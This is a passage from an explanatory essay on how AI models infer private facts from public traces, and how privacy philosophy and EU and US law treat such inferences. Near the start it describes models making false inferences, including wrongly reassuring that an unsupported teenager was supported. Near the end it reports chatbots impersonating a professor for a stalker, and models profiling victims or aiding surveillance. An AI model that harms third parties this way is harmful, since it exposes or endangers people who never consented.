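Wrong guesses can also affect people other than the participant. One Priva-See example was a guess that the participant or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. The participant confirmed it, but if it had been false, it could have changed how people saw the child and would have suggested something about the parents' and siblings' health.

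Ding and colleagues distinguish between two harms. A model can infer something true that a person did not mean to reveal, or it can attribute to someone a state of mind that the evidence doesn't support. The second harm includes false reassurance. For example, the model inferred that the teenager in their study who reported no support at all was well supported by friends. A parent or school counsellor who trusted that answer might have stopped asking whether the teenager had support.

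## Why rules about disclosure do not cover inference

Most privacy rules apply when a person hands over information. They rest on the *control view*, according to which privacy is a person's control over who learns what about them. The philosopher Andrei Marmor defended a version of this view in 2015, arguing that everyone has an interest in a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves, including the ability to show different sides of themselves to different people. Dorota uses that control when she tells her sister about the separation but not her employer.

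Companies usually apply this view by publishing a notice of the data they collect, asking for consent, and letting users hide or delete posts. These measures often work badly even for posts. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large social platforms with built-in language models and found that half explicitly feed users' posts to the models. In leaks they examined, AI search tools often kept showing profiles, some with phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. When the researchers reported the problems, only one platform indicated that it would act. Fixing these problems would still not protect Dorota, because no post mentioned her separation.

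### How an inference bypasses consent

Dorota never typed the separation into a form, so no company had reason to ask whether it could keep that fact. Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, points out that someone who consents to the collection of ordinary data has not consented to the collection of the sensitive facts a company predicts from it. He wants companies to name those facts in advance. But a company can disguise a prediction with a label, for instance by calling a person's likelihood of developing cancer an "insurance risk coefficient". And the provider of a general-purpose model could not list everything the model might infer, since that depends on what users ask.

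Dorota willingly shared some of the cues herself. If a platform had asked her about this summer's holiday photo, she would have agreed to publish it, because it shows her and her son on a beach. The risk comes from combining the photo with other traces, and she cannot assess every combination. Four traces can be combined in 11 ways, and 20 traces in more than a million. Hiding a post may not help either. If she hid this year's photos, anyone who remembered those from the previous nine summers could notice that they were missing.

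Models learn what the cues mean from other people's data. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) gives the example of sexual orientation on Facebook. Even if only a small percentage of its more than two billion users state theirs, the company has several million examples from which to learn which behaviour goes with which orientation. It can then predict the orientation of everyone else, including users who deliberately left the field blank. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority" in a 2014 book chapter. The examples can even be anonymous, because the company needs only the correlation, which would remain if Dorota withdrew all her own data.

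Other people also supply cues about a person, and their control over their own information can conflict with hers. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz imagine identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test, learns he is predisposed to a heart disease, and posts the news. Carl had taken a similar test years earlier and told no one. Anyone who knows they are identical twins can now work out Carl's predisposition. If privacy includes both Peter's power to share facts about himself and Carl's claim to keep others from learning facts about him, either that power or that claim has to give way.

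Munch and Mainz think that such a conflict can limit what people may share about themselves only in very special cases, and the twins may be one. They reason that a duty must depend on facts that the people who have it could in principle find out. Peter knows that he has a twin, but someone who posts a picture of a car cannot know which predictions it will help a company make, or about whom. Asking everyone to share less to protect strangers would therefore be a poor substitute for consent.

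Refusing to answer can also give a person away. Suppose that 5% of the married people in a group have separated in the past year, and that none of them posts on their anniversary. How much their silence reveals depends on what everyone else does:

| Share of couples still together who post | Chance that a silent person has separated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

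When more intact couples post about their relationships, a separated person's silence reveals more, even though that person's own behavior has not changed. Fewer of the people who stay silent are then in intact couples, until silence is nearly as revealing as an announcement. Consent forms rest on the assumption that refusing leaves the other side knowing nothing, which fails once most people consent.

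### Whether drawing the conclusion wrongs anyone

Anyone with access to a capable agent could ask about Dorota. If privacy is control, she may already have lost her privacy, even if nobody ever asks. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson raised this kind of objection in her 1975 article "The Right to Privacy". In her example, a neighbour invents an X-ray device that sees through walls. The people next door lose control over who can see them as soon as he has the device, but Thomson thought he violates their right to privacy only when he uses it on their house.

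For Thomson, whether someone violates a person's right to privacy depends on how they find something out. Spying through a wall can violate the right, but merely knowing something about the person cannot. She wrote that "none of us has a right over any fact" to the effect that others shall not know it. She also thought that people can waive the right by accident. If a couple shout at each other with the windows open, a passer-by who stops to listen does something "Not Nice" but does not violate their rights.

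Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, note that Thomson does not discuss inference, but that the same logic would seem to cover it. By that logic, someone who has waived their claim over a school photograph has also waived it over whatever a viewer can work out from the photograph, such as how happy they were at the time.

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends an Inference Principle, which holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this means his kidneys have failed. Tom infers this at once, and it is hard to see what he did wrong. He learned about the dialysis from Smith and about kidneys from a textbook. Mainz argues that if each step was acceptable, the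 result is acceptable too.

Mainz also argues from freedom of thought. Most people accept that a racist thought violates nobody's rights until the thinker acts on it, and an inference is also a thought. He doesn't think that using a machine changes this. If a data scientist trains a model on public data and the model predicts his neighbour's vote from the neighbour's pickup truck, Mainz sees no violation, even if the neighbour wanted to keep his politics to himself.

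The principle applies to fewer real investigations than it may seem to, because it requires the investigator to have obtained all the information legitimately. The agent in Paleka and colleagues' study, for example, could search commercial databases that contain leaked records. Mainz also accepts that Tom would have acted illegitimately if he had deceived Smith into supplying the premises, as a friendly chatbot with hidden instructions might do. Mainz assumes that the inferences in his examples are correct and doubts that false beliefs about a person violate their privacy at all, so his argument does little to defend the many wrong guesses that models make.

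Rumbold and Wilson argue that inferring information about someone can violate their right to privacy. Their main example is Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. People who signed up received an alert when the app detected signs of distress in the public tweets of anyone they followed. Samaritans did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned or ask their permission, and said that "user privacy is not an issue" because the tweets were public. Following a public outcry, the charity took Radar offline permanently nine days after its launch.

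Rumbold and Wilson argue that Samaritans misread what posting in public means. In their view, a person waives a right only by intending to. Someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car has not given the car away. Likewise, someone who publishes one fact has not waived their claim over another fact that they did not know it revealed. Rumbold and Wilson imagine Annabel, a famous actress who puts her genetic code online to promote medical research. Brian, a geneticist, deduces from it that she has a rare disorder and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish the code but not the diagnosis, so Brian violates her right to privacy.

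On this view, the duty covers only information that an observer has reason to think the person wants to keep private. Detecting flu from tweets is probably acceptable, because people who tweet about their coughs seldom mind others knowing, but detecting suicidal thoughts is not. An observer who notices that Dorota is telling people about her separation in a careful order has evidence that she wants it kept quiet, and so has a duty to stop looking.

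Their account also applies within families. If a woman is hiding the loss of her job and her brother knows that she is hiding something, he infringes her right by working it out from her behaviour over dinner. Rumbold and Wilson accept this, but add that nobody has a duty to avoid a conclusion they cannot help drawing, and that an infringement can be justified, for example if the family needs to know so that it can support her.

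Mainz thinks these qualifications are not enough. Suppose the data scientist knows he will not be able to help guessing his neighbour's politics once he sees the truck. He could still look away when the neighbour drives home, so on Rumbold and Wilson's account he seems to have a duty to do so, even though the neighbour is eager to show him the truck. Mainz also doubts that waiving a right has to be intentional, because consent is an act of communication and people sometimes communicate things they did not intend.

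The truck example is a good reason to reject a duty to avoid noticing things, but it gives less support to someone who sets out to investigate. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch proposes that every violation of the right to privacy can be described as a kind of *inquiry*, meaning that someone wants the answer to a question and takes steps towards it. In one of his examples, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that all her conclusions are false. Linda has kept her secrets, but Shoshana has violated her right by inquiring. Munch offers inquiry only as a necessary condition, so an inquiry need not be a violation. The condition still distinguishes a colleague who happens to notice Dorota's maiden name in the race results from an old classmate who tells an agent to find out whether Dorota is still married.

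Mainz's argument from legitimate steps is weakest when applied to agents. Glancing at someone in the street is acceptable, but following them all day is not, even though it consists of many glances. An agent's run is mostly searching, and the final deduction may be the smallest part of it. The Inference Principle covers only the deduction, so it doesn't settle whether the searching was legitimate.

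A correlation yields only a probability, whereas X-raying a safe shows what is inside. In *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) argues that some statistical inferences are nevertheless as objectionable as looking in the safe, though he does not say which ones. One common explanation of why privacy violations are objectionable is that others may misuse what they learn. Ines's manager might pass her over for promotion merely because she is probably pregnant. Munch therefore suggests that people have an interest in *credal privacy*, which concerns how confident others are about their private affairs as well as what others know.

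Mainz replies that the two cases differ because the person with the X-ray device obtained the information illegitimately. The disagreement is about whether an inference is wrong because of how someone reached it or because of what it exposes its subject to.

Mühlhoff is concerned with how institutions treat people. Under his 2021 definition, someone violates a person's *predictive privacy* by predicting sensitive information about them from many other people's data, without their knowledge or against their will, if the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction need not be correct. He objects in particular to crossing the *prediction gap*. A model might support the statement that 56% of women with Ines's cues are pregnant. An insurer that then records her as "pregnant" crosses the gap by treating a bet on one outcome as a fact.

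This covers the false positives that Mainz sets aside, but it may condemn too much. Mühlhoff (2023) writes that accuracy does not make it more legitimate to treat people differently on the basis of a prediction, which seems to rule out offering earlier cancer checks to smokers. But he accepts that the protection has to be balanced against the benefits of prediction, which leaves the difficult decisions to case-by-case judgement, as Rumbold and Wilson do when they allow justified infringements.

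### Contextual integrity and the inferred pregnancy

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* offers another way to judge such cases. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient can tell a doctor something intimate without losing privacy, but the doctor would breach a norm by repeating it at a party. Five parameters describe a flow: subject, sender, recipient, type of information, and *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information is shared.

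Suppose Ines has told only her midwife that she is pregnant. A firm that sells staffing forecasts runs a model over employees' public posts and tells her manager that she is probably pregnant.

| Parameter | Ines tells her midwife | The firm tells her manager |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ines | Ines |
| Sender | Ines | The forecasting firm |
| Recipient | Her midwife | Her manager |
| Type of information | Her pregnancy | An estimate that she is pregnant |
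| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her care | For a fee, without her knowledge |

Under the usual workplace norms, an employer learns of a pregnancy from the employee, when she chooses to announce it. The firm's report breaks that norm even though the posts were public. The theory handles this case better than the control view because it doesn't require identifying a moment when Ines gave up control over the information.

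Contextual integrity is harder to apply to the inference than to the report that follows it. Ines never told the firm she was pregnant, so there is no original flow of that fact whose norms the firm could have broken. Chen and colleagues argue instead that people and institutions publish the cues for limited purposes, as when a university announces its prizewinners, and that a stranger who collects them to build a profile breaks the transmission principle under which they appeared. This argument works well where the purpose is clear. But an open post has no obvious limits on who may read it or why, so one could reply that its author accepted any reader, for any purpose.

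If the manager instead sees Ines's posts in the normal way and works out alone that she is pregnant, no one has passed that information to anyone. Contextual integrity may then give no grounds for complaint until he tells someone, though other principles, such as fairness in promotion, still apply. Followers of Thomson would be content with that result. If he pastes the posts into a chatbot, he creates two new flows of information, one from him to the company that runs it and one back to him, and both can be judged.

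If a model wrongly guesses that Ines is pregnant, no information about her has flowed. Nissenbaum's theory can still cover the guess if the type of information is "a claim about her health", whether or not the claim is true. Norms may also shift, and the practice may come to look normal if many employers start buying such forecasts. Nissenbaum answers that people should also judge a practice by whether it serves the purposes of its setting. It is hard to see what workplace purpose requires the manager to know about a pregnancy before Ines is ready to tell him.

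### Effort as a form of protection

Practical obscurity can be the basis of a moral claim, although writers usually present it as a fact. Dorota cannot reasonably ask the running club to keep its results secret, but she might reasonably ask that nobody make it trivially easy to combine them with her photographs, her sister's comments and ten years of anniversaries.

Rumbold and Wilson describe a program called Creepy, which someone wrote as a warning. It collected every public photo and tweet from a chosen account, extracted their locations and drew a map. A single location reveals little, but the map showed clusters around the person's home, workplace and favourite places. The data was already public, yet it seems plain that a stranger who mapped someone this way would wrong them.

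One reason is that the effort of an investigation deters people with weak motives, since few will pay for days of work out of idle curiosity. It also limits how many people can be investigated. At the prices in Paleka and colleagues' contest, an employer with 1,000 staff would pay $284,000 to have professionals investigate them all and $16,000 to have the agent do it equally well. A manager who would never have spent $284,000 on gossip might find $16,000 in a recruitment budget.

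In *Privacy, Publicity, and the Right to Be Forgotten*, Carnegy-Arbuthnott (2023) considers what claims people have when someone draws new attention to information that is legitimately on the public record. Right-to-be-forgotten rules make old information harder to find through a search engine but leave it in the archive, so they already treat ease of access as important in itself.

A critic could say that people have no right to have information about them stay hard to find. A good library catalogue also makes information easier to find, and nobody thinks that librarians wrong the people mentioned in the books. The effort of searching also protects people unequally, since wealthy people could always hire investigators, and it helps officials who want journalists to miss something in the public record.

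The best reply is that people relied on their traces being hard to find. When Dorota's sister commented on the photo of the kitchen, she reasonably expected a few dozen friends to read the comment and forget it. Agents later made searching easier, so the comment exposed more than it had when she wrote it. This argument is strong for traces that people left before agents existed. It is weaker for newer ones, because people who know what agents can do have less reason to expect obscurity. It still has some force, since Dorota did not choose what the club or her sister published. The objection about journalists calls for a public-interest exception, which would rarely cover a physiotherapist's marriage.

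### Where to put a rule

A rule could forbid people to draw such an inference, act on it, or pass it on. A rule against drawing it would protect Dorota earliest, while she can still decide who learns first. To meet the objection that it would police thought and be unenforceable, the rule could restrict only deliberate investigation, as Munch's idea of inquiry suggests. Asking an agent to investigate someone is an act, and it usually leaves a record with the company that runs the agent. Some investigations would still be justified, such as a woman checking whether a man she is about to meet has been violent.

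A rule against acting on the inference would target the most visible harm without forbidding curiosity. Mainz himself accepts that a company may wrongly use a legitimate inference, for example to manipulate voters. But such a rule would often fail because people in Ines's position rarely learn why they lost a promotion. In a 2021 article, Mühlhoff suggests showing people the inference, stated as a probability, before anyone acts on it, so that they can contest it. This could work for an insurer that scores thousands of customers. But a manager with a private hunch would have no reason to comply, and if he did, Ines would have to confirm the pregnancy or lie about it.

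Even people who disagree about inference can often agree on a rule against repeating inferences to others. Rumbold and Wilson point out that someone who cannot help overhearing a quarrel can still keep quiet about it. Someone who is told an inference gets the conclusion without the effort and usually without the doubt, so repeating it can matter even if anybody could have worked it out from the same public traces. A 40% chance that Dorota has separated can become "Dorota has separated" by the time a second person hears it. Adrian Kwek's opinion piece in The Straits Times, *AI can uncover others’ secrets. Can we resist judging and sharing?* (2026), treats privacy as depending partly on what people choose to do with what AI pieces together, beyond what regulation can achieve.

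Sometimes the worst harm comes from one particular person learning a fact, even if they never pass it on. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of someone who is hiding from one loved one that they were adopted, and would not care if anybody else knew. A controlling former partner who finds out whether a woman has met someone new can do great harm without telling anyone. A rule that covered only gossip between people would not apply to him. But if he gets the answer from a chatbot, the chatbot is passing the inference on. A rule about disclosure could therefore apply to the company that provides the chatbot, without anyone having to police what he thinks.

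## How the law treats inferred facts

Existing law covers many inferences that organisations make about people, but very little of it applies to a private person who asks a chatbot about somebody else. For example, a forecasting firm might sell Ines's manager an estimate that she is pregnant, the manager might ask a chatbot the same question himself, and an old classmate might ask a chatbot whether Dorota is still married. The law would treat these three cases differently even if the model and the posts were the same each time.

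### Inferences as personal data in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments can be personal data. European regulators had already written in 2007 that information does not have to be true to be personal data. A file that lists Dorota as "probably separated" therefore holds her personal data, even if the inference is wrong.

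The GDPR binds the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs a legal ground to do so. If it got the data from somewhere other than the person, it normally has to tell them within a month, so the forecasting firm should be writing to Ines. People can also demand a copy of their data, have errors corrected, object to the processing and in some cases have the data erased. If the firm doesn't write to Ines, she can use these rights only if she suspects that it exists.

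The right to correct personal data is hard to apply to a guess. If the firm records a 56% chance that Ines is pregnant and she isn't, the figure may still be accurate for women with her cues. The Court has also held that these rights don't cover the reasoning behind a conclusion. In *YS* (2014) it ruled that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself the applicant's personal data, although the facts in it were.

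Later rulings give people more protection against scores. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a probability about someone is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding about a contract with that person. The GDPR allows such decisions only in limited circumstances. In 2025 the Court added that the person can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. The rule on automated decisions may not apply if a manager treats the forecast as one factor among several.

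### When ordinary cues count as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing *special categories* of data unless an exception applies. The categories include health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. Pregnancy and illness fall under health. Marital status is not on the list, so an inferred separation is ordinary personal data, which a company can often process by arguing that its legitimate interests outweigh the person's.

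The leading case on inferred sensitive data is *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in August 2022. Lithuania required people in public service, and heads of bodies that received public money, to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and published declarations online. Most readers can infer a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name. The Court held that the data were sensitive because they could reveal orientation "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", as quoted by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The ruling covers data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive facts, according to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

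A partner's name makes orientation nearly certain, whereas the cues about Ines support only a probability. Two later rulings suggest that this difference may not matter much. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), on online sales of pharmacy medicines, it held that a customer's order was health data even though the medicine might be for somebody else.

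The Court has not said how probable an inferred fact must be for the rule to cover it. In Ines's group, 5% of the women are pregnant, and nobody would call that figure health data about her, but most lawyers probably would if it were 76%. Without a threshold, the rule could cover nearly everything, since almost any photograph slightly changes the estimated odds of some illness. If the threshold were high, a company could avoid the rule by keeping its guesses vague.

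Article 9 also has an exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". A company might invoke it because Ines published her posts, but she never published the pregnancy. The Court has read the exception narrowly. In a case that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, it held in 2024 that his public remark about his sexual orientation did not allow the company to process other data about it for advertising. The exception fits facts that a person has disclosed far better than facts inferred about them, and a friend's congratulations are not the person's own disclosure.

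### Purely personal use

The GDPR does not apply to a private individual engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". This exemption probably covers the old classmate who asks about Dorota out of curiosity, so she would have no claim against him under the GDPR, however intimate the question.

Two rulings limit the exemption. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, put up web pages about her fellow volunteers and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court held in 2003 that publishing this to an unlimited audience was not a household activity, and that the remark about the foot was health data. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that a home security camera that also filmed the public footpath fell outside the exemption. If the classmate posted the chatbot's answer about Dorota publicly, the GDPR would therefore apply to the classmate. It applies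 to Ines's manager as soon as he asks about her for work.

The regulation's preamble adds that it still applies to companies that provide the means for personal use, so a chatbot company has duties even when its user has none. If the chatbot concludes that Ines is pregnant, the company has processed what is probably health data about a woman who never consented and may never have used its service. No court has settled how Article 9 applies when a user requests such an answer about a third person.

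Ines would also have trouble enforcing any rights against the company. It may have stored the conversation under the manager's account, and it can refuse her a copy if giving her one would infringe his rights. If the manager has deleted the conversation, the company may have nothing left to give her. If he worked out the pregnancy in his head without writing anything down, the GDPR never applied because no data processing took place.

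### Search results and the structured overview

European law has protected obscurity most directly in *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González complained that a search for his name led to 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property over social security debts. The Court held that Google was a data controller and could be required to remove the links from results for his name, even though the newspaper had published the notices lawfully. It reasoned in part that searching a name gives any user a structured overview of the person, assembled from facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect.

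That reasoning applies with more force to an agent, which also draws conclusions, but the remedy fits less well. Dorota could ask a search engine to stop showing the running club's results under her name, and the company would have to weigh her interest against the public's. But since no page reports her separation, she would have to know in advance which harmless-looking pages could reveal it. Removal also affects only searches for her name, so an agent could still reach the page through the club's own site.

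### A proposed right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law protects inferences less than the data people provide, because the rights to know about, correct and erase data were designed for input data. The right they propose would cover *high-risk inferences*, which invade privacy or damage reputation and are hard to verify, yet are used to make important decisions.

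Before using such an inference, a controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the result. In the earlier table of 10,000 women, the forecasting firm would have to admit that 238 of the 538 women it flagged were not pregnant. It would also have to justify letting anyone's holiday posts affect a promotion, and accurate predictions would not be enough to do that.

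No legislature has enacted the right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose. The rulings on scores and explanations give people part of this right, but only for automated decisions. The proposed right would also bind only data controllers, so it would not bind the classmate.

### The attempt to narrow the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission came close to proposing a change that would have reversed the Lithuanian ruling. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, limited special categories to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact. The draft excluded anything derived by "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", according to the trade publication PYMNTS. This wording closely follows that of the ruling.

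The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, illustrated the effect with a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones, notices regular lunchtime visits to a clinic and infers a health condition. The inference would have lost its special protection, and the employer could have kept it on record for decisions about promotion. The company would still have needed a legal ground to process the inference, because it would have remained ordinary personal data.

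The Commission removed the change before publishing the package, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). Inferred health data therefore remain sensitive data.

Two other proposals in the package still matter here. One would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. According to a note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the exception should apply only where the controller does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the system anyway. A firm that sells pregnancy forecasts clearly aims to process such data. The provider of a general chatbot could argue that it does not, even when a user asks for sensitive information.

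The other proposal concerns the legitimate interests of AI companies. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and the privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. However, noyb is a campaigning group interpreting a draft, and the text does refer to the existing right to object. If noyb is right, Dorota would lose more protection than Ines, because a legitimate interest can justify processing facts about a marriage but does not lift the ban on processing health data.

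White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also rejected the Commission's proposal for a narrower definition of personal data. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Its members presented a first draft report in July and tabled over 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in December 2026 that a split in the largest party group had paused the Parliament's talks. For now the GDPR applies unchanged.

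### Inferences under American state law

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Several states have their own laws, some of which explicitly cover inferences. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to create a profile of a consumer. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health data that a company derives from other information, including by machine learning.

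| | California Consumer Privacy Act | My Health My Data Act (Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2020, with major changes in 2023 | Since 2024 |
| Who is bound | For-profit businesses above certain size limits | Companies and nonprofits of any size that serve people in Washington |
| Inferred pregnancy or illness | Covered, with extra limits as sensitive information | Covered |
| Inferred separation | Covered as ordinary personal information | Not covered |
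| What a person can demand | A copy, correction, limits on some uses of sensitive data | Consent beforehand, a copy, deletion, a list of recipients |
| Who can enforce it | Mainly the state | The state, or the person in court |
| Who falls outside | Private individuals, small firms, most nonprofits | Private individuals, government agencies, people in their role as employees |

A member of California's state assembly asked whether a consumer's right to see their data under the first law extends to inferences that a business generates internally. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that it does (Bonta and Lee, 2022, *Opinion No. 20-303*). According to the law firm WilmerHale (2022), the right covers an inference only if it derives from information that the law treats as personal and the business uses it to build a profile. The business can still keep trade secrets about how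 it made the inference (Loeb & Loeb, 2022). An attorney general's opinion doesn't bind the courts, but they usually give it weight.

Consumers often have a right to a copy of an inference but not to its deletion. California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, not inferences the business made. A separate law, the Delete Act, partly fills this gap for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since August 2026, registered brokers have had to act on deletion requests that Californians send through a single state website.

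Both state laws exempt publicly available information, which is what agents mostly use. California's exemption includes material that a business reasonably believes the consumer has made available to the general public. Bonta and Lee considered it irrelevant whether a business had found its sources in public repositories, which suggests that the law covers an inference even if its sources are exempt. But a business could cite WilmerHale's first condition and argue that an inference drawn only from public posts does not derive from personal information in the legal sense. If that argument is right, the California law does not cover a dossier built only from such inferences.

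Washington's attorney general has published guidance that addresses the Target story. Under that guidance, a retailer that gives shoppers a pregnancy score based on their purchases holds protected health data, even if none of the purchases were medical. Washington's exemption for public information is also narrower, because the consumer must have made the information public, so a friend's congratulatory reply would not qualify. But the Act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting as employees, so it might not protect Ines from her employer.

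### Practical obscurity and the mosaic theory

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for a man's criminal record. The individual arrests and convictions were mostly public, but the records were scattered among courthouses and police stations. The US Supreme Court held that the compiled record was private enough to withhold, and it called the interest at stake "practical obscurity". The ruling lets federal agencies refuse to release such a summary, but it doesn't stop anyone from compiling one.

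The *mosaic theory* holds that when police combine observations that would be harmless one at a time, this can amount to a search, for which the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant. A federal appeals court applied the theory in 2010 to four weeks of GPS tracking of a suspect's car. The court gave the example that one trip to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but the same trip followed by a visit to a baby shop suggests that she is pregnant.

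In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the police had carried out a search when they obtained months of phone location records from a telephone company. It stressed how much such records reveal when taken together, including visits to doctors. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. The police had obtained only a couple of hours of location data from Google, and the government argued that this was too little to amount to a search. The Court disagreed by 6 votes to 3, because even short monitoring can expose a person's family, political and sexual life.

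*Chatrie* relies less on the mosaic theory than *Carpenter* did. If a single hour of location data is protected, nobody has to calculate how much data must be combined before protection applies. But the Court tied this protection to the source of the data. It reasoned that people don't share their location history in the ordinary sense, since their phones produce it as a by-product of daily life. Dorota did share her photographs, and police generally don't need a warrant to read public posts. It remains undecided whether a government agent who combines thousands of public posts could be conducting a search.

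The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government. Against a private investigator, Dorota would have to rely on tort law, which lets people sue each other for certain wrongs. One is *intrusion upon seclusion*, a highly offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued General Motors for investigating him, New York's highest court held in 1970 that gathering information others already knew was not an intrusion, although sufficiently overzealous surveillance in public could be. An agent reading open web pages looks more like someone gathering information that others already know. Another wrong, publicising private facts, normally requires telling the public at large, so a manager who tells one colleague doesn't commit it.

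### Pregnancy, illness and employment

Employment law covers Ines much better, because it mostly governs what an employer does with a belief, not how the employer formed it. In the EU, treating a woman worse because of pregnancy is sex discrimination, and employers can't dismiss a worker between the start of pregnancy and the end of maternity leave except for unrelated reasons. In the US, the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 prohibits employers with at least 15 staff from refusing someone a job or promotion because of pregnancy.

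The EU directive on pregnant workers defines a pregnant worker as one who has informed her employer of her condition. Read literally, this definition would exclude a woman whose employer had inferred her pregnancy. The Court of Justice rejected that reading in *Danosa* (2010), holding that denying protection where the employer had learned of the pregnancy by another route would defeat the directive's purpose.

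The law is less clear when the inference is wrong. American courts disagree about whether the 1978 act protects Ines if her manager passes her over because of a pregnancy that doesn't exist. Disability law is clearer. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects someone whose employer regards them as having an impairment, even if they don't have one, unless the supposed impairment is minor and would last six months or less. Henrik could sue if his employer dismissed him in the mistaken belief that he had cancer, but he would have a weak case if the employer had only thought he was having a routine operation. Dorota has even less protection, because federal law does not prohibit private employers from discriminating by marital status as such, though some states, including California, do.

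The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers from even seeking genetic information about their staff, including illnesses in employees' families. An employer who happens to read in a newspaper about the illness of an employee's relative does not violate the act, but one who searches public sources for such information does. The act shows that a legislature can forbid employers to look something up without policing what they happen to notice.

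The firm that sold the forecast also has obligations under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which requires companies that assemble information about individuals for employers to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. The employer needs the person's written permission, and must show them the report before acting on it. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle federal charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without meeting such duties. These safeguards may not apply to a manager who gets the same dossier by running an agent himself, because he buys no report from such a company.

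Discrimination claims also depend on proof. A woman who tells her manager that she is pregnant and loses a promotion a month later can point to the conversation. Ines told only her midwife, so her employer can plausibly answer that nobody at the firm knew. EU law shifts the burden of proof to the employer only after she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. Her best evidence would be a record of the manager's question to the chatbot, which she could probably obtain only by suing, and only if somebody had kept it.

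## Who asks such questions, and what models refuse

The law mostly doesn't restrict an old classmate who asks a chatbot whether Dorota is still married, so the company that runs the chatbot largely determines whether he gets an answer. That company has to set one policy for everyone who might ask, including people who mean harm.

Stalkers are among the people who ask such questions. In 2025, a Massachusetts man pleaded guilty to stalking a university professor. He had given chatbots her home address and other personal details and instructed them to pose as her, and they invited strangers to her house. The chatbots did not have to infer anything, because he already knew the facts.

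Fraudsters have also used models for interpretation. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal who used its model Claude to analyse data stolen from people's browsers and build profiles of the victims. Browsing histories contain much stronger cues than public posts. Huq and Sancho argue in *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes* that criminals can now process LinkedIn posts and pictures automatically to prepare personalised attacks. Their employer, Trend Micro, sells protection against such attacks.

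Governments and their suppliers are the best-documented users. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts it had traced to China. Their operators had used ChatGPT to fix code for a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations and was meant to pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. They had also used ChatGPT to analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas.

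*This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina) reports that Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces, is testing a tool that uses a matched face to look for the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and online accounts. Amnesty International's *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders Breach International Law* (2026) calls for a ban on systems that police, welfare and migration authorities use to estimate who is likely to break a rule. These systems need not use a language model, but they too can treat a probability as a fact about one person.

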